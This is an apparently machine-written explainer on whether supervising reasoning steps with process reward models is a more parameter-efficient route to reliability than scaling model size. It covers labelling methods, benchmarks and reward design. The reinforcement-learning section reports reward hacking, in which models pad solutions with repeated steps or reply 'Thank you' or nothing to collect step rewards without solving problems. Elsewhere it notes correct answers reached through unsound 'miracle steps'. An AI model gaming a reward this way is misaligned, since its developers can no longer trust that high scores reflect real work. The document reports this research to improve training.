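# Is supervising the reasoning process a more parameter-efficient route to reliability than scaling model size?

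## What is being compared when reasoning supervision is set against model size?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The best models now solve olympiad mathematics problems and write working software, but they still make mistakes. Developers have two broad ways to make those mistakes rarer. They can build a larger model, or they can use process supervision, which means giving feedback on the individual steps of a model's reasoning and not only on its answers. Larger models cost more to train and run, so it matters whether feedback on steps can make a smaller model as reliable as a larger one.

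### Parameters and pretraining

The standard measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) likens them to knobs. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one small processing unit in the network affects another. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters, and the largest models are hundreds of times bigger. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it as the largest model to date whose parameters anyone can download.

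Many large models need more than one parameter count, because in a "mixture-of-experts" design only a fraction of the parameters are used to produce each word. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550B parameters, with 55B active at a time. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count determines how much arithmetic each word takes. A claim that a small model "matches" a large one can therefore mean quite different things depending on which count is used.

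A model picks up most of its general ability in pretraining, which adjusts its parameters over an enormous amount of text so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 pretrained solely on next-word prediction. This training doesn't check whether an argument is valid. The case for scaling is that larger models tend to get more steps right anyway, as a by-product of predicting text better. Process supervision comes later, once a model can already write plausible solutions, and targets the validity of the steps directly.

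### Grading the answer or grading the steps

Giving feedback on reasoning steps requires a model to show them. Language models do this by writing out a "chain of thought" before giving an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the practice to a 2022 prompting trick, in which asking a model to think step by step noticeably improved its answers to simple logic and math problems. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to do this without prompting.

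A model can reach a correct answer through a faulty step, so grading its answer is different from grading its reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained at DeepMind. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then wrote the nonsensical step "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

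Outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final answer alone, gives this solution full marks, and training on such marks makes the model more likely to write similar solutions. Process supervision marks the step about two days in a day as wrong. When the final answer is wrong, outcome supervision shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while process supervision also locates it. This extra information is harder to get, because a computer can check a final answer against a key, but judging a step takes a person or another model.

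Either kind of feedback can train the generator, the model that writes the solutions, or the verifier, a separate model that scores them. A verifier trained only on whether final answers were right is an outcome reward model (ORM), and one trained to score each step is a process reward model (PRM). In best-of-N, the simplest way to use a verifier, the generator writes N solutions to a problem and the system submits the one with the highest score. Majority voting, which needs no verifier, submits the most common final answer instead. Lightman and colleagues kept their generator fixed and supervised only the verifier, so they compare process and outcome supervision as ways of choosing among the same solutions.

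A verifier has parameters of its own, which complicates comparisons of parameter counts. Uesato and colleagues' step-trained verifier was the same size as their 70B generator, so counting only the generator leaves out half the system's parameters.

There are also two reasons for caution about what step feedback can achieve. First, it grades the written text, which may not reflect what the model computes internally. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal causal effect on the answer. Second, most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and OpenAI conceded in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that nobody knew how far the results would carry beyond it. Uesato and colleagues expected the choice of feedback to matter more in other fields, because in mathematics a bad step usually spoils the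 answer, so grading answers already does a fair amount to discourage bad steps. In other fields bad behavior can raise the score; for example, a system that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

### How step errors compound

Individual steps matter because small error rates compound over a long solution. If each step is right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all n steps are right with probability p<sup>n</sup>. A 20-step solution is entirely right about 82% of the time if each step is right 99% of the time, and about 98% of the time if each step is right 99.9% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore cuts the solution's failure rate from about 18% to about 2%.

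Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to estimate how long a task a model can complete. The number of steps it can take before its chance of getting every step right falls below s is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). The last column below uses s = 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right | Steps until success falls below 50% |
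|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The arithmetic favors neither route, because an increase in p has the same multiplied benefit whether it comes from more parameters or better feedback. Lightman and colleagues use the same multiplication in their verifier, which scores a whole solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct.

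Sinha and colleagues state that this simple model assumes accuracy stays constant from step to step, errors are independent, and the system never corrects itself, so one error ruins the task. These assumptions are sometimes close to the truth. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that certain carrying mistakes in long additions occur roughly as if every difficult carry had the same independent chance of error, and the fit is particularly good for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

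Often it is not close. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and that models routinely revise earlier mistakes as they write. Its alternative formula gives the k key tokens one error rate and the other n − k a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e<sub>key</sub>)<sup>k</sup> × (1 − e<sub>non</sub>)<sup>n−k</sup>

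If every token in a 1,000-token solution had a 1% chance of being fatally wrong, the model would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 20 tokens carried that risk and the rest were nearly safe, it would succeed about 82% of the time. On this view, success depends much more on the number of hard steps than on the length of the text, and feedback on the easy steps would be largely wasted.

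Sinha and colleagues' own experiment found departures in the other direction, with accuracy falling faster than a constant error rate would predict. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then fed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. All but the 4B models, the smallest tested, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Earlier errors were part of the cause, since accuracy on later turns dropped when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier ones.

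The results for size were mixed. Larger models kept an accurate total for many more turns, and the benefit showed no sign of levelling off. But greater size did not reduce the models' tendency to follow their own mistakes, even above 200B parameters. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before each answer did not have this problem. This favors reasoning over size, but does not quite support process supervision, because the experiment did not test feedback on steps. *LEAD* (2026) similarly argues that scaling makes single steps more accurate but does not by itself stop errors from compounding.

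The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right. In one test it cites, models run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. The stronger models usually make money, but every model tested occasionally had its business collapse, and a collapsed business seldom recovered. This looks nothing like the smooth decay that independent compounding implies. The 82% and 98% figures therefore give a sense of scale but are poor predictions about any particular model.

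### Three claims inside one question

People who say that supervising reasoning is more efficient than scaling may have any of three claims in mind:

1. A smaller model with step feedback reaches the same accuracy as a larger model without it.
2. It reaches that accuracy at a lower total cost, counting training, labels, checking and answering.
3. At the same accuracy, it makes fewer hidden errors or gives fewer inconsistent answers.

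Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for the others. A system could be very parameter-efficient, for example, and still save no money. The systems that Uesato and colleagues tested wrote 96 solutions to each problem before choosing one. The computation needed to write a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters, so a 7B model that writes 96 solutions does about as much computation as a 670B model that writes one of the same length, even before counting the verifier. Labels add to the cost, and Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps.

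Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained one version of their 70B model using only final answers and another to imitate solutions written by people, which they count as a form of process supervision. With majority voting, the two got 23.5% and 22.3% of final answers wrong, so accuracy alone would suggest that the extra supervision made almost no difference. But among problems with a correct final answer, the answer-trained model's solution contained at least one wrong step 19.8% of the time, against 11.4% for the model trained on written solutions. The researchers call this share the trace error. Their estimates are noisy, and the ranges overlap.

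Increasing model size does not obviously eliminate hidden errors either. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, catalogued the ways a 4B model reached right answers by unsound reasoning (for example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4). They then picked 32 problems on which every correct answer they had seen from the small model was of this kind, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, used unsound reasoning in 4 of the 29 problems it answered correctly, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did so in 12 of 25. The problems were chosen to cause trouble, so these are not everyday error rates, and newer models may well do better.

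### Why forecasters care

The number of parameters that supervision can replace matters for forecasting AI progress because it affects how much hardware a given level of ability requires and who will be able to run it. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 7B model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card, while Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and need a rack of data-center chips. If step feedback were worth a hundredfold increase in size, abilities that now require the rack would soon run on a desktop computer, and controls on the supply of advanced chips would do less to contain them. But if the gain appears only when the small model writes and checks hundreds of attempts, producing an answer would still require much of that hardware.

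Sinha and colleagues point out that, because accuracy per step compounds over a task, the length of task a model can complete may keep growing exponentially even while that accuracy improves by less and less. A forecaster who looks only at short tests could therefore wrongly conclude that gains from reasoning supervision or from scaling have plateaued.

Developers of leading models combine the two routes. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a large DeepSeek model against a verifier that looks for flaws in a proof and then grades it, because "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning". This is close to process supervision, except that the verifier grades the proof as a whole instead of grading each step. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Moshkov and colleagues used a similar design with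 the 550B Nemotron and scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

Leading developers all scale their models and supervise their reasoning, so the useful comparison is between what another doubling of parameters would add and what the same effort would add if put into supervising and checking the reasoning. More checking can also stop helping. In the olympiad run, all six submitted proofs were ready after 1,464 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). The system used about 3,300 more GPU-hours before the contest ended, without gaining any points.

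## How are reasoning steps labelled, scored and put to use?

A process reward model (PRM) is usually an ordinary language model that developers have retrained for a new task. It reads a problem and a partial solution and outputs a probability, p, that the latest step is correct. The training data are solutions whose steps already carry labels: y = 1 for a correct step and y = 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss, summed over all the steps:

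loss = −[y log(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is close to zero when correct steps get probabilities near 1 and wrong steps get probabilities near 0. Because the verifier learns to reproduce its training labels, it tends to repeat any systematic mistakes in them.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to label reasoning steps is to have people do it. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative, and stop at the first negative step. Stopping there saves money and avoids having to label later steps that build on the error, where the right label is unclear. For example, if step 3 wrongly concludes that x = 2 and step 4 doubles it to get 4, step 4 is valid algebra but its result is wrong.

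Human labels are expensive and far from perfect. Lightman and colleagues accepted anyone who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, so the labels could still contain many errors. Harder problems also require experts, who are scarcer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired experts with doctoral-level mathematics and assigned at least three to each solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of five experts agreed on where the first error was. Among the flawed solutions to olympiad-level problems that they kept, the first three experts agreed only about half the time.

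Monte Carlo rollouts need no human judgment of steps, only the correct final answer to each problem. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution off after a given step and had a model, the "completer", finish it N times. They then counted how many of the N endings reached the correct answer, and turned the count into one of two labels:

- hard label = 1 if at least one ending is correct, otherwise 0
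- soft label = number of correct endings ÷ N

If 3 of the 8 endings generated from a step are correct, the step gets a hard label of 1 or a soft label of 0.375. A 7B completer generated eight endings per step to label about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems).

The method reduces human labor but requires more computing, since a ten-step solution needs 80 endings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Step-GRPO* that it needs more than 20 times as many rollouts as supervision by final answers. Shao and colleagues acknowledged the heavy computing load but judged it much cheaper than paying people.

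Rollouts mislabel steps because they measure whether a particular completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose the completer makes eight tries from a step, each with a 10% chance of success. All eight fail 43% of the time, which gives the step a hard label of 0 even if it was correct and the rest of the problem is hard. At least one succeeds the other 57% of the time, which gives the step a label of 1 even if it was wrong and the completer repaired the mistake or reached the right number by luck.

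More tries make the first kind of mistake rarer and the second more common. This fits a check by Shao and colleagues, who labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels were right 86% of the time with four endings per step, and accuracy fell with more endings. An older automatic method, which looks for matching steps in a reference solution, was right 75% of the time. Since all the steps came from GSM8K, 86% is probably too high an estimate for harder problems.

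In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, report disappointing results from rollouts on a larger scale. They therefore also had a large general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each solution and judge its steps. The judge only has to read a solution, while rollouts require finishing it dozens of times. It typically errs by being too lenient. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, it passed 91% of flawless solutions but located the first error in only 37% of flawed ones.

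Rollouts and judges fail in different ways, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both located the first error at the same step. This "consensus filtering" kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the remaining solutions found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on the unfiltered rollout labels. The drawback is that every solution has to go through both procedures.

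Programs can check some reasoning steps. A calculator can check a line of arithmetic, a test suite can check a piece of code, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every line of a proof written in its formal language. These checks take little compute and are almost never wrong about what they check. But most reasoning is in ordinary language, so a person or a model must translate it first, and the translation may change its meaning. A program may also check only part of a step. In the face-mask problem from the previous section, a calculator would confirm that 6 × 2 = 12 but would not check the claim that there are two days in a day.

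Newer methods take labels from inside the model. For instance, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence in a step from how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens among its experts.

### Can the verifier find the first error?

ProcessBench tests PRMs on errors that experts have already located. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections. For each solution, the PRM must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Models break their text into lines very unevenly, so Zheng and colleagues first had a language model redivide each solution into more uniform steps.

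A verifier that approved everything would be right about every flawless solution, so the benchmark combines two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error, and b is the share of flawless solutions it passes, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

One 7B PRM, which Zhang and colleagues trained on the original Math-Shepherd labels, passed 95% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7 out of 100. The table below shows F1 scores on the same scale, averaged over the four collections. The three PRMs with a single source of labels all started from the same 7B model.

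| Verifier | Source of step labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | none | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | rollouts and judge, filtered | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | rollouts and judge, filtered | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | none | 61.2 |
| 7B PRM | people (264,000 samples) | 56.5 |
| 7B PRM | judge (860,000 samples) | 46.5 |
| 7B PRM | rollouts (860,000 samples) | 40.1 |
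| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model | none | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | none | 19.9 |

Training on human labels gave much better error detection than training on rollout labels, with less than a third as much data. This held even on olympiad problems, although the labellers had seen only MATH problems. Labels also mattered more than size. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B started from the model in the bottom row, and step training raised its score from 19.9 to 73.5, above that of a general model ten times larger. Making the PRM itself ten times larger added only another 4.8 points. However, the small PRM's result relied partly on the 72B general model, which had judged the steps in its training data.

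The prompted judges in the table date from 2024, and current frontier models would probably score much higher. Specialized PRMs seem to have improved more slowly. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result, although the paper's newer method beat it on the MATH portion. Other benchmarks test more than finding the first error. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, which sorts errors into detailed types, and MR-Ben, which extends the task to subjects such as medicine, biology and code.

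Finding errors turns out to be a different skill from picking right answers. When Zhang and colleagues used the three 7B PRMs with a single source of labels to choose among eight solutions to each problem, their order reversed. The one with rollout labels chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time, the one with judge labels 65.3%, and the one with human labels 64.9%. These gaps are small, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. (The PRM with filtered labels did better than voting, at 67.6%.)

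The likely explanation is that best-of-N counts only final answers, so a PRM loses points if it rejects a right answer because of a wrong step. Right answers with a wrong step are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% of those from GSM8K. A best-of-N test can also hide large differences in the ability to find errors. Of the two 72B verifiers in the table, the PRM scored twice as high as the outcome reward model at finding errors, but only slightly higher at choosing answers (69.3% to 68.9%).

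Developers who tune a PRM for best-of-N may end up with something closer to an outcome reward model. In four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest step score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. Few PRMs are good at catching errors in solutions that still reach the right answer. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located the error 54% of the time, while every open PRM from other developers did so less than 30% of the time.

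### From step scores to a solution score

To compare whole solutions, the system has to combine the step scores p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub> into a single number, S. There are four common ways to do this:

- **Product:** S = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>
- **Minimum:** S = min(p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>)
- **Last step:** S = p<sub>n</sub>
- **Average:** S = (p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>) / n

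Multiplying the step scores penalizes length, because small doubts compound just as small errors do in a long solution. Twenty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.67, lower than the 0.70 for five steps that each score 0.93. The minimum doesn't have this bias, but it depends entirely on one score. The average can stay high despite a fatal error, since nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05 average 0.90.

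A weighted vote combines these scores with majority voting. Each solution votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its score, and the system submits the answer a with the largest total:

V(a) = sum of S<sub>i</sub> over all solutions i whose answer is a

Here is an invented example with four candidate solutions to one problem:

| Candidate | Answer | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step | Average |
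|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| B | 12 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| C | 18 | 0.96, 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| D | 24 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Majority voting gives 12, because two candidates agree on it. The product rule picks C and gives 18, largely because C is short. The minimum rule picks D and gives 24, because D has no weak step. The last-step rule picks B, and the average picks D. Weighting the vote by the products gives 12 again, since the products for A and B sum to 0.76, compared with 0.67 for C.

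In practice, the method of combining step scores often matters less. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of test problems right with the product of the step scores and 77.6% with the minimum, and a weighted vote didn't noticeably improve on either. Shao and colleagues found that weighting the vote by Math-Shepherd's scores raised a 70B generator's accuracy on MATH from 44.5% with the PRM alone to 45.2%, but lowered it on GSM8K from 93.2% to 92.4%. They concluded that adding a vote can reduce accuracy when the verifier is already strong enough for the task.

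The best rule for combining step scores depends on where the labels came from. A PRM trained on soft rollout labels predicts the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so its score for the last step reflects all the earlier steps. Multiplying such scores counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

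Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, found that, with soft labels, ranking solutions by their highest step score worked better than ranking them by their lowest. For one 7B model on GSM8K, the highest score gave 80.3% accuracy and the lowest gave 77.8%. With hard labels the order reversed, with 78.1% for the highest score and 79.2% for the lowest. They explain that an imperfect completer makes soft labels too low, so a low score is often noise, whereas one lucky completion can make a hard label too high. They also got better results by ignoring the earliest steps, where rollouts are least informative about whether the step was sound.

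### Ranking, searching and revising

Math-Shepherd's process reward model chose a correct answer on 44.5% of 500 MATH problems when picking from 256 solutions per problem by a 70B generator, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. The verifier had about half as many parameters as the generator on MATH and the same number on GSM8K. When a 7B verifier ranked the 70B model's solutions instead, it did worse than majority voting. This limits how many parameters a developer can save by pairing a large generator with a small verifier, at least when the verifier learns from rollouts.

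A PRM can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. In a beam search, this might work as follows:

1. The generator writes 16 different first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the system keeps the best four.
3. The generator writes four possible next steps for each of these, which gives 16 partial solutions again.
4. The system repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions are finished, then submits the one with the highest score.

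For ten-step solutions, this search takes 160 written steps, as many as best-of-N with 16 full solutions, but it doesn't continue lines that the PRM has already rejected. An early mistake by the PRM can therefore remove the only sound line. Rollout labels suit this job better than they suit error-finding, because the search has to pick the partial solutions most likely to reach a correct answer, and rollouts measure that likelihood.

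A third use is revision. Deng and colleagues generate a full solution, find the lowest-scoring step, keep everything before it, and have the model rewrite the rest. They repeat this until the answer stops changing or they reach a fixed number of rounds. The PRM only needs to rank the steps within one solution well enough to find a useful place to restart, so its scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

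### Rewarding steps in training

A PRM's scores can also be used to train the generator through reinforcement learning, whereas ranking, searching and revising leave it unchanged. The generator writes solutions, receives numerical rewards for them, and becomes more likely to write whatever earned high rewards. The reward can come once, at the end of a solution, or after each step.

Shao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with step rewards and, separately, with rewards from an outcome reward model. Step rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while outcome rewards raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. But the process reward model (PRM) became less useful as a verifier after the model was trained with step rewards. When the PRM was used to pick among 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems, it beat majority voting by 37.3%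 to 35.1% before this training but trailed it by 41.1% to 42.3% afterwards.

A more serious problem is that the generator can learn to earn rewards without solving problems. Standard reinforcement learning credits step t with its own reward plus all the later ones (usually shrinking rewards that are further away, which is left out here):

G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + r<sub>t+1</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>

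Suppose each step earns a reward between −1 and 1, and a flawed four-step solution gets 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.6, for a total of 1.6. If the model adds five harmless restatements of the problem, each scoring 0.9, the total rises to 6.1, but the solution is no more correct.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models earned very high total rewards by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies is to reward the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, so that most of the terms cancel and extra steps add little. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) still finds models repeating early steps to collect partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward when the reasoning goes in circles. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), some models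 instead learn to write extremely few steps, again without getting more answers right.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with a minimum. If w is the worst step in the solution, then

G<sub>t</sub> = min(r<sub>t</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub>) for t ≤ w, and G<sub>t</sub> = 0 for t > w

In the example above, the first three steps are now worth −0.8 and the fourth is worth 0. Filler would also be worth −0.8 before the error and 0 after it. Padding no longer helps, because adding numbers to a list can never raise its minimum.

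With summed rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 training steps. The PRM had scored planning higher than attempts at a solution, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. Rewarding only correct final answers gave an average of 48.3% and took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

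Taking the minimum delayed exploitation but did not end it. Around step 270, rewards jumped while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you" or with nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it scored these openings as harmless, and those scores could not reflect the fact that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing in every run that relied only on a PRM.

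The best remedy tested was to also check final answers on just a tenth of the training problems. This kept training stable and raised the average score across the five benchmarks to 53.3%. The stability is more convincing than the higher score, because nearly all of the improvement over the PRM alone came from one benchmark with 40 problems. On the other four, the average gain was about half a percentage point.

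Li and colleagues also object that using the minimum step score as the reward puts too much weight on detours. A model that tries an idea, notices that it fails and drops it may get the same low reward as one that builds on the failed idea, and reasoning models backtrack constantly. Li and colleagues instead pool all the step scores into one reward for the whole solution, with extra weight on early steps and a mild penalty for length. A 1.5B model trained this way scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 28.7%. The best of the models trained from the same starting point with rule-based rewards scored 32.5%, a difference of about one problem out of 30. The training also gave more weight to correct final answers than to the step scores.

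## Does supervising steps beat supervising only the answer in a model of the same size?

When a small model with step feedback beats a larger model without it, the step feedback may not be the reason. The small model has also had extra training on the task, and feedback on final answers might have helped it just as much. Uesato and colleagues report that, with only a few worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540B PaLM got 25.6% of GSM8K problems wrong and DeepMind's 70B model got 41.5% wrong. Process supervision, in the form of training on solutions written by people, cut the 70B model's error rate to 22.3%. Training on final answers alone cut it to 23.5%, which is also lower than PaLM's.

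In models of the same size, supervising steps beats supervising only the answer in some settings but not others. Feedback on steps is clearly better for choosing among solutions to hard math problems, provided the labels are accurate, and for training models on long tasks that they almost always fail at first. On easy problems, feedback on answers gives about the same accuracy and costs much less. It also works well in training when a program can check the answers and the model already gets some of them right.

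### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues varied how they trained the 70B generator and how the system chose among its 96 solutions to each problem. The ranges for trace error in the table below reflect disagreement between human raters. The low figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and the high figure if either did.

| What the generator learned from | How the system chose | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
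|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Written solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
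| Written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The researchers compare a trace error of 3.8% for the system that used a PRM throughout with 12.4% for the best system whose generator learned directly from final answers. But the 12.4% covers only generators that never trained on written solutions. A generator that learned from written solutions and then from final answers had a trace error of 3.7%.

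Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating people's solutions and from having a verifier of some kind. Labelling the verifier's training data step by step added little. Using the PRM instead of the ORM to choose among the same solutions corrected about nine of 1,319 final answers. It also removed about two flawed solutions from every 200 with a correct answer, which is far less than the disagreement among raters.

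The ORM was hard to beat because it had learned to judge steps much as a PRM does. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

The experiment was also a weak test of step labels because the PRM was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the ORM's parameters, making it effectively an ORM with some extra training. Final answers required much less annotation than written solutions, at one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds.

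A verifier can also make a system more reliable by letting it decline to answer when its best solution gets a low score. With a PRM and the generator trained on written solutions, declining 30% of the problems cut the error rate on answered problems from 14.1% to 2.7%, and declining half cut it to 1.5%. An ORM gave a similar fivefold reduction at 30%, but the reduction was only threefold for a generator trained on final answers alone. Cleaner reasoning seems to help both kinds of verifier identify reliable solutions.

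PaLM had a trace error of 14.0%, about the same as the 70B generators that learned from final answers, so its extra parameters evidently did not remove hidden errors. But PaLM was not trained on GSM8K and had no verifier, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Harder problems and many more labels

Lightman and colleagues found a much larger advantage for step labels. They used a stronger base model, harder problems from MATH, and about 80 times as many step labels, which they published as PRM800K. The dataset covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions they gave to labellers had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest PRM, so the PRM had missed at least one mistake. They estimate from a smaller experiment that choosing solutions this way makes each label about 2.6 times as useful.

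The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM selected a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem.

This comparison alone doesn't show that step labels made the difference, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, but nobody had picked out its most misleading solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with smaller models, which had used about 200 times less computation in pretraining. They took up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

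- **Steps:** the large PRM judged each step.
- **Whole solution:** the large PRM judged only whether the solution as a whole was sound.
- **Final answer:** a program checked the answer against the key.

Verifiers trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, and those trained on whole-solution labels did noticeably better than those trained on final answers. The gap between step labels and whole-solution labels is the better evidence for process supervision, because both kinds of label came from the same judge and differ only in whether they show where the mistake is. The gap between whole-solution labels and final answers reflects the harm done by solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

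However, the judge was a much larger model that had learned from 800,000 human labels. The experiment shows that step labels are valuable to a developer who already has a good source of them, but not that a developer with only a small model and an answer key could produce labels of that quality.

Problem difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement with Uesato and colleagues. In ProcessBench, correct answers reached through a wrong step were rare on grade-school problems but common on olympiad-level ones. Labeling the answer is therefore nearly equivalent to labeling the steps on easy problems, but on hard problems it trains an ORM on many solutions that are marked correct despite bad reasoning.

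Lightman and colleagues also tested the large verifiers on exams released after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data, using 100 solutions per question. These included AP exams, which are for American high-school students taking college-level courses, and the AMC, a mathematics competition.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
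| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
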